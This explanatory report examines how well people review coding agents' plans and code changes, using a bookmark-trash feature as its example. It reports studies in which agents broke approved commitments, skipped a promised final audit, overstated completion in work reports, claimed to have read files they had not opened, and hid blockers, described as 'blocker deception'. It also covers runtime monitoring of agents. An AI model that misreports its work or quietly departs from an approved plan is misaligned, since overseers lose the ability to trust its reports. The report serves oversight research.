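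These experiments support giving reviewers a short, specific instruction rather than a long list. For the Karakeep plan, "look for any way a bookmark in Trash could be lost before its owner deletes it" would be closer to the successful security instruction than "review this plan carefully". It would direct the reviewer to the 30-day cleanup and perhaps to what happens to a bookmark's tags. But nobody in these experiments reviewed a coding agent's plan, so the eightfold improvement in finding two security flaws in code doesn't show how much a specific instruction would help reviewers find a missing step in a plan.

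A specific instruction also works only if whoever writes it knows which kinds of fault matter. Braz and colleagues knew to specify security because they had planted the flaws themselves. A team with a new agent may not yet know what mistakes the agent tends to make in its plans. A reviewer who concentrates on lost bookmarks may also pay less attention to a setting that the ticket ruled out.

An instruction also cannot supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, such as knowledge of a promise made to users. But an instruction to check how long the company may keep deleted data could still help, because it would give the reviewer a reason to ask someone who knows.

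## Whether agents do what the approved plan says

Suppose a reviewer notices that the Karakeep plan doesn't mention search, and the agent adds a step to keep trashed bookmarks out of search results. The correction helps only if the agent then follows that step. Several studies from 2026 examined how often agents follow their plans and how far people can trust the reports agents write when they finish.

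### Why approval does not bind an agent

Plan mode restricts the agent only until a person approves the plan. After that, the plan is usually just text in the agent's context, the material the model reads before choosing each action. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans "advisory and without enforcement". The model chooses each step by reasoning about its current situation, such as a new error message, and can choose one that isn't in the plan. The context also fills with file contents and command output as the agent works. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan then loses influence, because language models make less reliable use of material from much earlier in a long context.

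Some departures from the plan are necessary, as when the Karakeep agent discovers that search keeps its own copies of bookmarks, and software that blocked every unplanned edit would prevent them. But a person who has seen only the plan cannot tell a sensible departure from a forgotten step. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

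### What happened to 32 approved plans

Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two features for Karakeep to see whether reviewers' corrections reached the code. One feature was the Trash, and the other was a way to arrange and pin bookmarks by hand within a list. Eight developers used Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5, and eight used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each developer planned one feature in the agent's own plan mode and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' planning tool, which lets a reviewer comment on individual parts of a plan and add acceptance criteria. The researchers varied which feature and which tool came first.

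None of the developers knew Karakeep's code, and 14 of the 16 had at most five years' experience. They revised each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out reliably on its own. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human intervention, each starting from a clean copy of the code, and the developers never saw the results.

Felder and colleagues next went through all the requests the developers had made during review. They selected those that appeared in the accepted plan and concerned the software's behaviour, how to build it, or tests and other evidence. This left 51 commitments from 18 of the 32 planning sessions. The researchers compared each commitment with the changed files, the log of the agent's actions and the test results, and found that the agents had kept 42.

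| | Agent's own plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Commitments kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying it out | $3.29 | $4.15 |
| Runs that added test cases | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Runs that made an existing test fail | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
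| Runs that passed type checking | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The review times include the time the agent spent revising the plan. Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision with each tool, so extra rounds do not explain the longer Waypoint reviews. They made more separate requests and comments with Waypoint, 83 compared with 54. They also felt more ready to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

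The difference between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 is large, but the two sets contain different kinds of commitments. Developers asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and only six times without it. A promise to add a particular test is easier to keep than a promise to reorganise the code. Some sessions also produced several commitments, so one run that stopped early could break more than one.

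The experiment compared whole workflows, so it cannot show which part of Waypoint made the difference. It could have been any combination of the developers' longer reviews, the different plan format, and Waypoint's instruction to the agent to check off each acceptance criterion as it worked.

In the published counts, agents working from plans made without Waypoint kept all seven commitments about what the software should do, but only four of the other 11, which concerned tests, checks and ways of building the feature. With Waypoint, they kept at least 16 of 18 such commitments. At least on tasks like these, a reviewer who asks for a 30-day retention period is therefore fairly likely to get it, but has more reason to confirm that a requested final check took place.

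### The commitments that agents broke

The researchers also wrote tests of the two tickets' requirements, 15 for the Trash and 13 for the list ordering. All 32 runs passed every test, as did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan. The tests covered the database and the server, but not the screens or the background programs that update search.

One run in ordinary plan mode passed all the ticket tests even though the agent stopped after the server work. The agent made none of the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, and its code failed type checking.

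Another developer saw that the Trash would require changes in 83 places that fetch bookmarks, so they asked for a shared data layer, a single piece of code through which the rest of the app would fetch them. The plan made this layer its first phase. The agent wrote the layer but connected only one of the places to it. It then added the condition that hides deleted bookmarks to each of the others, across 34 files. Trashed bookmarks can stay hidden this way, so the tests pass. But anyone who later adds a view has to remember the condition, which the developer had tried to prevent.

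A third developer wanted to guard against forgotten requirements. The agent copied the whole ticket into the plan and promised to finish by comparing its work with every requirement, every exclusion and the acceptance criterion. It never carried out this audit, which appears in the log only where the agent repeated the plan. The code may still have met every requirement, but the developer had asked for the audit so that they would not have to assume it did.

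Both broken commitments in the Waypoint plans concerned the interface. In one case, the agent wrote the server code for restoring something but left out the controls the reviewer had requested. In the other, the reviewer wanted the server to order a list before the page appeared. The plan explicitly ruled out ordering it afterwards in the browser, but the agent did so anyway. A colleague who read the diff without the plan would probably see nothing wrong, because the forbidden method is a common way to do this.

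The agents carried out other decisions precisely. One developer asked for a 30-day Trash that showed how long each bookmark had left. The finished page displayed "auto-deletes in N days" and took the 30-day period from a single shared setting.

### How closely agents follow a standard workflow

Fifty-one commitments are too few to show how plan-following varies between models or tasks. Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, although the plans in those runs were much less specific. The agent had to fix reported bugs in real software projects, and was tested with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

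The plan was the same for every bug. It came from SWE-agent's built-in instructions, and no user had reviewed or approved it. It had four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that makes the bug appear.
3. Patch: change the code.
4. Validation: test the change.

Liu and colleagues compared eight settings. One used this standard plan and another had no plan. One left out reproduction and another left out validation. One added runs of the project's existing tests at the beginning and end, and another added a summary of the changes before submission. One moved the patch ahead of reproduction. The last repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

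To measure how closely a run followed its plan, they combined three numbers between 0 and 1:

Plan compliance = ∛(*C* × *O* × *F*)

- *C*, coverage, is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- *O*, order, is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- *F*, fidelity, is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that the plan does not include.

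In one of their examples, an agent read the code, changed it and submitted the result without writing or running a test. It completed two of the four phases, so *C* is 0.5. It did them in the right order, so *O* is 2/4, also 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so *F* is 1. Its compliance is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63. An agent that completed all four phases but started with reproduction would score about 0.91.

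The formula penalises a skipped phase twice, under both coverage and order. It also doesn't measure the content of the work. An agent that hid trashed bookmarks from the grid, forgot the tag view and ran a test that proved nothing could still score 1, because it completed every phase in order. A high score therefore shows that the agent followed the workflow, but not whether it kept a user's specific commitments.

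Compliance with the plan varied between the models. Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order, but added other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance was significantly higher in the runs that fixed the bug. The other two models showed no clear link between compliance and fixing the bug.

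All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without a plan, and more still with regular reminders of it. This fits the suspicion that a plan loses influence during a long run. But the reminders raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the others, so they may have helped partly by refocusing the agent on the bug.

Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced some bugs unprompted. When the plan left out only reproduction, they did so less consistently and fixed noticeably fewer bugs. An incomplete plan can apparently make an agent less likely to do useful work that the plan omits. If a reviewer approves a Karakeep plan that lists tests for deletion and cleanup but not restoration, the agent may be less likely to test restoration than if the plan had not mentioned tests.

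The DeepSeek-R1 results probably overstate the harm from poor plans. When the plan lacked reproduction, this model produced badly formatted commands in 349 runs, many of which ended early. But it also did so in 413 runs when the researchers only added a summary at the end, so almost any change to the instructions seems to have caused such errors.

The agents also failed to follow some changes to the plan. Devstral-small often reproduced the bug before patching it even when the plan put the patch first. Liu and colleagues do not recommend forcing agents to comply in every case. Sometimes the agent fixed a bug only when it had no plan, because the standard plan led it to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep trying to pass it.

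On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of bugs, average compliance was 13 per cent lower. The two DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and changing code without reaching validation. This comparison used only 31 tasks. Liu and colleagues restricted it to tasks that at least one of the models could solve with the standard plan, because the models solved almost none of the others.

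These models are well behind current ones, and a generic workflow differs from a plan that a user has just approved. An approved plan names files and features, which might make it easier for an agent to follow, but it also contains many more details that the agent could depart from. Felder and colleagues' experiment is small, but it is more relevant to plan approval.

### Correcting the agent while it works

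If agents lose track of a plan, software could watch them and intervene. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called LivePlan. Before each action, LivePlan uses fixed rules to compare what the agent is about to do with what it has done so far. If the agent is about to change code before finding the bug, or to submit a change it has not tested, LivePlan blocks the action and gives advice on the next step. For less serious problems, such as spending more than seven steps in a row on the same phase, it allows the action and gives the advice afterwards. Some of the advice is standard text, and a second, stronger model writes the rest.

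LivePlan raised the share of bugs fixed for all three models Liu and colleagues tested, on both collections of bugs. The gains ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, at an average extra cost of eight cents per bug. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 13 to 28 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three, rose from 53 to 58 per cent.

An existing method called SAGE did less well. It has the stronger model study a completed run and write a new plan, which the agent follows from the start. Two of the three models fixed fewer bugs with SAGE than without help. In one run, the new plan included a change to a file that did not exist. Because it followed the plan, the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a fix, although it had solved the same problem earlier with its ordinary instructions.

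Agents can ignore LivePlan's advice, just as they can ignore a plan. Among the runs that LivePlan turned from failures into successes, 72 had originally skipped or misplaced phases, and 37 of those no longer did with LivePlan. When an agent using LivePlan failed to fix a bug it had previously fixed, the advice was nearly always right and the agent had not followed it. In one such run, the advice correctly identified all five parts of the solution. MiniMax-M2.5 made some of the changes, but later decided that a correct one was wrong, undid it, and submitted an incomplete fix.

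LivePlan can refuse an action, which is firmer than giving advice, but it refuses at most five times in a row so that the agent does not get stuck. Its rules also recognise only general kinds of activity. They could delay an agent that was about to submit the Trash feature untested, but they don't cover the Undo message that the user had also approved.

### What a completion report is worth

A coding agent usually finishes by writing a short report on what it has done. For a person who approved the plan but does not want to read the diff, this report is the obvious way to check whether the agent followed the plan.

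*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the record of each agent's work. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69 per cent of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing a good deal of real work:

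- An agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests. It had sent the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.
- An agent replaced a text box with a drop-down menu in one form and reported that all changes were in place. The same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text boxes.
- An agent tested a plugin with a mock and assured the user that the program should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung.

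A Karakeep agent that hid trashed bookmarks from the grid but not from the tag view could write a similar false report, and passing tests would make it more convincing. Sorting out a false claim typically took three more messages from the user and less than six minutes of the agent's time. But in these cases the user had noticed the problem, and the consequences may be much worse when nobody does.

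Agents are also unreliable when they report how thoroughly they have checked something. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files and state what they had covered. They tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,140 runs. In 68 per cent of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although all the files would have fitted into its context. In 53 per cent of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the unread files.

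Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The developer who asked for a final audit of the Karakeep ticket would therefore have needed more evidence than a statement that the audit had taken place.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined final reports by coding agents whose task was to build or improve other agents. The record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but it suggests that a user can usually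 believe an agent that says a step is missing, and should check when it says everything is done.

Newer models still fail to mention some of the problems they run into. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models performed about as well as their predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

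An approved plan can make such an omission more misleading. Suppose the Karakeep plan includes a test with a real search index, but the agent has no search server to run it on. If the agent reports only that the Trash is in place, a user who remembers the plan will probably assume the search test passed.

The plan and the report also usually come from the same agent, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the work is complete. Waypoint asks the agent to attach evidence to each criterion, such as the output of a test, which is better than a bare "Done". In Felder and colleagues' experiment, the agents could check 161 criteria themselves, and they marked all of them complete and supplied evidence for each. A reviewer can examine this evidence, but the agent chose it. The two broken commitments in the Waypoint plans may not have been among the 161 criteria, and if so, even perfect records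 would not have revealed them. Another 49 criteria needed human judgement, and nobody assessed those during the runs.

Another AI model can check the agent's report against the full log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 per cent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector could catch many reports like the one about the wrong repository, but it doesn't check the work against the approved plan. If the agent leaves out the Undo message and doesn't mention one in its report, the detector has no false claim to find, and somebody still has to compare the result with the plan.

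## How the size and order of a code change affect what reviewers catch

To compare an agent's work with its plan, a reviewer has to read the diff, which may be very long. In one of Felder and colleagues' runs, the agent edited code in 34 files to add the condition that hides deleted bookmarks. A reviewer might spot a mistake in the third file and overlook the same mistake in the thirtieth. Most research on how the size and order of a change affect review concerns code that people wrote, but it gives some idea of how much a diff review can catch after plan approval.

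### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Programmers often advise each other to review at most 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. Such limits date back to the first formal inspections. Fagan set reading rates for his inspectors, and *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the software company Smart Bear, describes his procedure as covering up to 250 lines. The 400-line limit comes from a case study that Smart Bear finished at Cisco Systems in May 2006.

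Over ten months, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing program, before adding it to the codebase. They used a review tool made by Smart Bear, which recorded the length of each change, the time spent reviewing it and the defects logged. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, described this to Dr. Dobb's as lightweight review, without meetings or printouts. The data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

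In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the programmer Conley was wary of the study because it read like a sales pitch for the tool. Conley says Smart Bear did not fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so it read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. It counted as a defect every code change that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counted as much as a serious bug.

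Smart Bear then calculated defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. According to its summary in CM Crossroads, density fell sharply once a change was longer than 200 lines. The company concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the maximum. Reviewers who read quickly also found fewer defects per line, and Smart Bear suspected that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour was not really looking at the code.

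Density is not a detection rate, because it also depends on how many defects the code contains:

defects found per 1,000 lines = defects present per 1,000 lines × detection rate

Reviewers can find fewer defects per 1,000 lines in a large change than in a small one even when they review both equally well. Suppose a 100-line change contains 5 defects, and a 1,000-line change, most of it moved or renamed code, contains 10. If reviewers find 60 per cent of the defects in each, they find 30 per 1,000 lines in the small change and 6 per 1,000 in the large one. Finding fewer defects at higher reading speeds doesn't necessarily mean worse reviewing either, since people read simple code quickly and it may contain few defects. Kemerer and Paulk's records are better evidence that speed matters, because they include defects that the reviews missed.

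Cisco's developers did not keep to these limits. The average change in the data was about 1,280 lines long, though a few enormous changes could explain the high average.

Smart Bear also reported a result relevant to anyone who reads a diff alongside its plan. In about 15 per cent of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide reviewers through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have checked only that the code did what the notes said, without asking whether that was the right thing to do. Smart Bear read 300 of the reviews with notes and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes or discussed effects elsewhere in the codebase.

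An approved plan could lead a reviewer to do the same kind of matching, so it is encouraging that Cisco's reviewers mostly didn't. However, the benefit at Cisco seems to have come from authors rereading their own code, and an agent can write notes on its diff without finding its mistakes.

### Larger changes and split changes

An experiment with planted errors avoids the problem with defect density. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, took three real changes to a text editor, one small and two large, and added more errors to the few already in them. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed the small change first and then the large ones in random order. None had worked on the editor before.

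| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Errors present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share of errors found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Approximate reading speed, in lines an hour | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |

The errors in the large changes might have been harder to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared errors of one type. In the small change, one piece of code passed a column's old and new positions to another in the wrong order. Reviewers found this error 76 per cent of the time. Change A contained two similar errors, and reviewers found each 32 to 40 per cent of the time.

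This is much stronger evidence than Cisco's that reviewers miss more in large changes. Tiredness explains little of the difference, because reviewers did about as well on the mix-ups when change A came last as when it came second. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers just put less effort into each line. The speeds in the table, calculated from the average times, fit either explanation.

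A limit on lines is still a crude guide, and a short diff doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Change A was twice as long as change B, but reviewers found the same share of errors in both. Much of A was code that had been moved, while B altered the logic of the editor's search. At 233 lines, B was well within Smart Bear's maximum, yet reviewers missed about two thirds of its errors. A team that knows its own codebase might do better.

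*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting up a code change helps reviewers. The 12 professional developers and 16 students who took part first got to know a small arcade game by adding features to it. They then reviewed two changes to the game, one that gave an enemy new behaviour and one that reorganised existing code. Half received both changes in a single pull request, and the other half in two separate ones. The code contained three planted errors.

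| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the work did not help people find errors, nor did it significantly change how long they took or how well they understood the purpose of the changes. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and that could be a fluke because di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

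With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even combined, the two changes were only about 100 lines long. Splitting a 2,000-line pull request from an agent might help more, especially if a different person reviews each part.

Splitting a change could also hide some errors. If Karakeep's restoration code were in one pull request and the 30-day cleanup in another, each might look correct to its reviewer. Somebody would have to consider the two together to notice the race condition in which cleanup erases a bookmark that its owner has just restored.

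### Files at the end of the list

GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* analyzes 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for how much of each file had changed, how many people had commented and whether the file was a test.

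Reviewers can leave fewer comments without missing more bugs, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

One of the bugs resembled the reversed comparison in the Karakeep cleanup. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code checked for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. When this bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61 per cent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it was in the last file. The odds of finding it were 64 per cent lower in the last file.

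The other bug was a missing instruction that made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. People found it 52 per cent of the time when it was in the first file and 43 per cent when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. A file's position therefore seems to affect whether people find some bugs, but two bugs are too few to show which ones.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. But about three quarters did not think a bug's position had affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice that their attention has dropped.

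*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in the history of real projects. It describes the earlier experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64 per cent more likely to be found than bugs in the last, but that figure applies to only one of the two bugs and is a difference in odds, not in probability.

Their own study covers 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. Each pull request changed at least two files. For every changed file, Rahman and colleagues looked up the next pull request that modified it. If a commit there changed the file and had a message with a word like "bug", "fix" or "crash", they concluded that the earlier review had probably missed something. They did this for 756,814 files:

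| Files | Share involved in a bug fix in the next pull request |
|---|---|
| All files | 57.5% |
| First in the list | 56.7% |
| Thirtieth in the list | 61.5% |
| In changes to 2 or 3 files | more than 60% |
| In changes to 10 files | 35.1% |
| In changes to more than 20 files | more than 59% |

These percentages leave out files that nobody modified again, many of which may have been fine, so they don't give the share of all reviewed files that had bugs. The measure can also attribute a problem to the wrong review or miss a bug entirely. Suppose a pull request for Karakeep's Trash changes the file that lists bookmarks, and the next one to touch that file fixes a crash that is several years old. Rahman and colleagues would count the crash against the review of the Trash pull request. If that review had missed a real bug, but an unrelated feature changed the file before anybody fixed it, they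 would count the file as clean.

They checked 384 sampled commits by hand and confirmed that their keywords identify bug fixes very accurately. The check does not show when the bugs arose or whether a reviewer could have seen them.

The effect of position is also tiny. The rates for the first and thirtieth files differ by less than five percentage points. The correlation between position and later bug fixes is 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05 per cent of the variation. With so many files, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

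The difference could also come from something other than the reviewers' attention. A file's position depends on its name, and names reflect what files do. In many Java projects, for example, tests come after the code they test. Programmers often add a test when they fix a bug, so test files near the end of the list would turn up in bug fixes even if their reviewers had missed nothing. Only changes to at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes a file's position with the size of the change. Rahman and colleagues did not allow for how complex a file was or how often it changed, and they describe their results as associations rather than causes. In their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 42 per cent said they followed the alphabetical order at all.

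Rahman and colleagues suggest that the rate is low for changes to ten files because very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones give them too much to read. They did not test this explanation, and they do not recommend ten files as a target. Another possibility is that many small changes are quick repairs to defect-prone files, which soon need repairing again. Krutauz and colleagues found that earlier defects were among the best predictors of later ones, which is consistent with this possibility.

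Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7 per cent. These reductions compound, so a file in a 12-file change has about 60 per cent lower odds of a comment than a file in a 2-file change. Reviewers may have read some of the files without comments carefully and found nothing to say. Still, in a diff as long as the one for Karakeep's Trash, a reviewer who leaves a dozen good comments may have said nothing about most of the files.

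Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than others. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap", but it does not show that comments are useless. Difficult code probably attracts both comments and bugs, and the later fixes don't include bugs that were fixed during review.

### Errors that depend on distant code

A reviewer can find some errors by reading a single line, but must combine information from several places to find others. In Baum and colleagues' small change, a call passed the column positions in the wrong order. The call looked reasonable on its own, so reviewers had to compare it with the code that received the positions.

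Baum and colleagues suspected that finding errors spread across the code depends on working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while thinking. After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a test that required remembering letters while solving arithmetic problems. People with higher scores tended to find more of the spread-out errors (a correlation of 0.24), but not more of the others. Some people with high scores found few of the spread-out errors, and time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than memory.

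The researchers also varied the order of the code, keeping related pieces together in one version and scattering them in another. Reviewers tended to work more efficiently when related pieces within the same files were together, but this could have been due to chance. The experiment had fewer participants than planned, partly because many people gave up during the large reviews, so it remains unclear whether a better order helps.

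Security reviews at Google show a similar pattern. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers must review every change. The case-control study compared 516 reviews in which somebody noticed a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one.

These numbers do not mean that reviewers catch 58 per cent of security defects, because the researchers collected the two groups separately. To find the successful reviews, they searched comments for 105 words associated with security and checked the results by hand. To find the unsuccessful ones, they started from security problems in the project's bug tracker and traced each back to the changes that had caused it. The kinds of defect differed greatly between the two groups:

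| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous operations | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after the program has released it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers are good at finding defects they can recognise from a few lines, but tend to miss those that require running the program or understanding much more of the code. The way the researchers collected the reviews may exaggerate this difference. Their search words included "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, so comments about these problems were easy to find. The search could miss a reviewer who caught a missing input check by asking "what if this is empty?",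 because that comment uses none of the search words.

Using a statistical model, Paul and colleagues then looked for features of a review that went with catching or missing a defect:

- Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change affected more directories, the folders that contain the files. This was the most informative feature in the model. Changes in many directories also tended to involve more files and more lines, so the result does not show whether length or spread was the problem.
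- Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews overall were more likely to miss a defect. Those who had taken part in a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file were more likely to catch one.
- Defects were more likely to escape in files that had already changed many times.
- If the change was meant to fix a bug, the odds that a reviewer caught the security defect were 4.55 times as high.
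- Reviews that stayed open for longer caught more defects, as did reviews between people who had often reviewed each other's work.

To explain the surprising effect of experience, Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that finding security defects takes a skill that ordinary reviewing does not teach. Frequent reviewers may also receive the hardest changes. Knowing the particular file seems to have helped more than having done many reviews. A developer who supervises several agents may get plenty of practice at reviewing without getting to know any part of the code well.

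The false premise in the Karakeep example would be harder to spot than any of the errors in Baum and colleagues' experiment. The reviewers in that experiment were shown both halves of each spread-out error. The Karakeep diff would not include the nightly job that deletes unused tags, because the agent didn't change it. Reading the diff is therefore a poor way to find the false premises that plan reviewers miss.

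### People who review agents' code repeatedly

Most participants in these experiments reviewed unfamiliar code once. People who work with agents review one pull request after another, and their habits may change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. Their 11,429 reviews date from the first seven months of 2025, and nearly all of the code came from Copilot, Devin, Codex or Cursor.

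The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no decision, so a low approval rate does not mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first to 36.8 per cent in the second. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28 per cent approved less often.

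Approvals of agent-written pull requests may have risen because people became less careful or because the agents' code became better. The size of the changes does not explain the rise, because the median number of changed lines stayed about the same over the seven months. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. People who reviewed several agents' work also became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, which would be a coincidence if only one agent had improved. But the companies updated all four agents during 2025, so they may all have improved.

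Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers approve more out of habit and inspect less. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

However, comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read. Reviewers usually comment on a fault and withhold approval, and they approve without comment when they find none. If agents made fewer mistakes, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality over time.

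The median time from opening a pull request to a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably waiting, so the figures do not show how long people spent reading.

Studies that compare agents with humans may also mislabel some agent-written code as human. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that developers open many agent-written pull requests under their own accounts.

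These results also come only from changes that received written reviews. Agarwal and colleagues found that the only person who examines an agent's pull request is often the developer who started the agent. If that developer also approved the plan, they are likely to miss the same misunderstandings in the diff that they missed in the plan.

To separate habituation from better code, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' pull requests over several months and see whether reviewers find fewer of them over time. Anthropic ran a short version of this test with permission prompts. Reading a diff takes more thought than answering a prompt, so any decline in what code reviewers catch may be slower than the one Anthropic saw.

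## Whether correcting a plan saves work

Dex Horthy reads plans mainly because one bad line in a plan can become hundreds of bad lines of code. Decades before agents existed, software engineers made a similar argument, that fixing a mistake after release costs 100 times as much as fixing it during design. That ratio comes from large projects in the 1970s, and more recent data show a much smaller increase in cost or none. If the 100-fold ratio held for agents' plans, even a careless plan review would save a lot of work.

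### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found, and he published the best-known charts of this effect in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In one of Boehm's charts, the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements rises 40-fold by acceptance testing. In another, costs on large projects rise 100-fold before delivery. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the data to large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). The IBM figures come from Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections.

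Boehm thought the ratio varied, and his own data showed that delay raised the cost of a fix less on small projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" deliberately. They put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture also reduces it in large systems, because most fixes then affect only one small part of the program.

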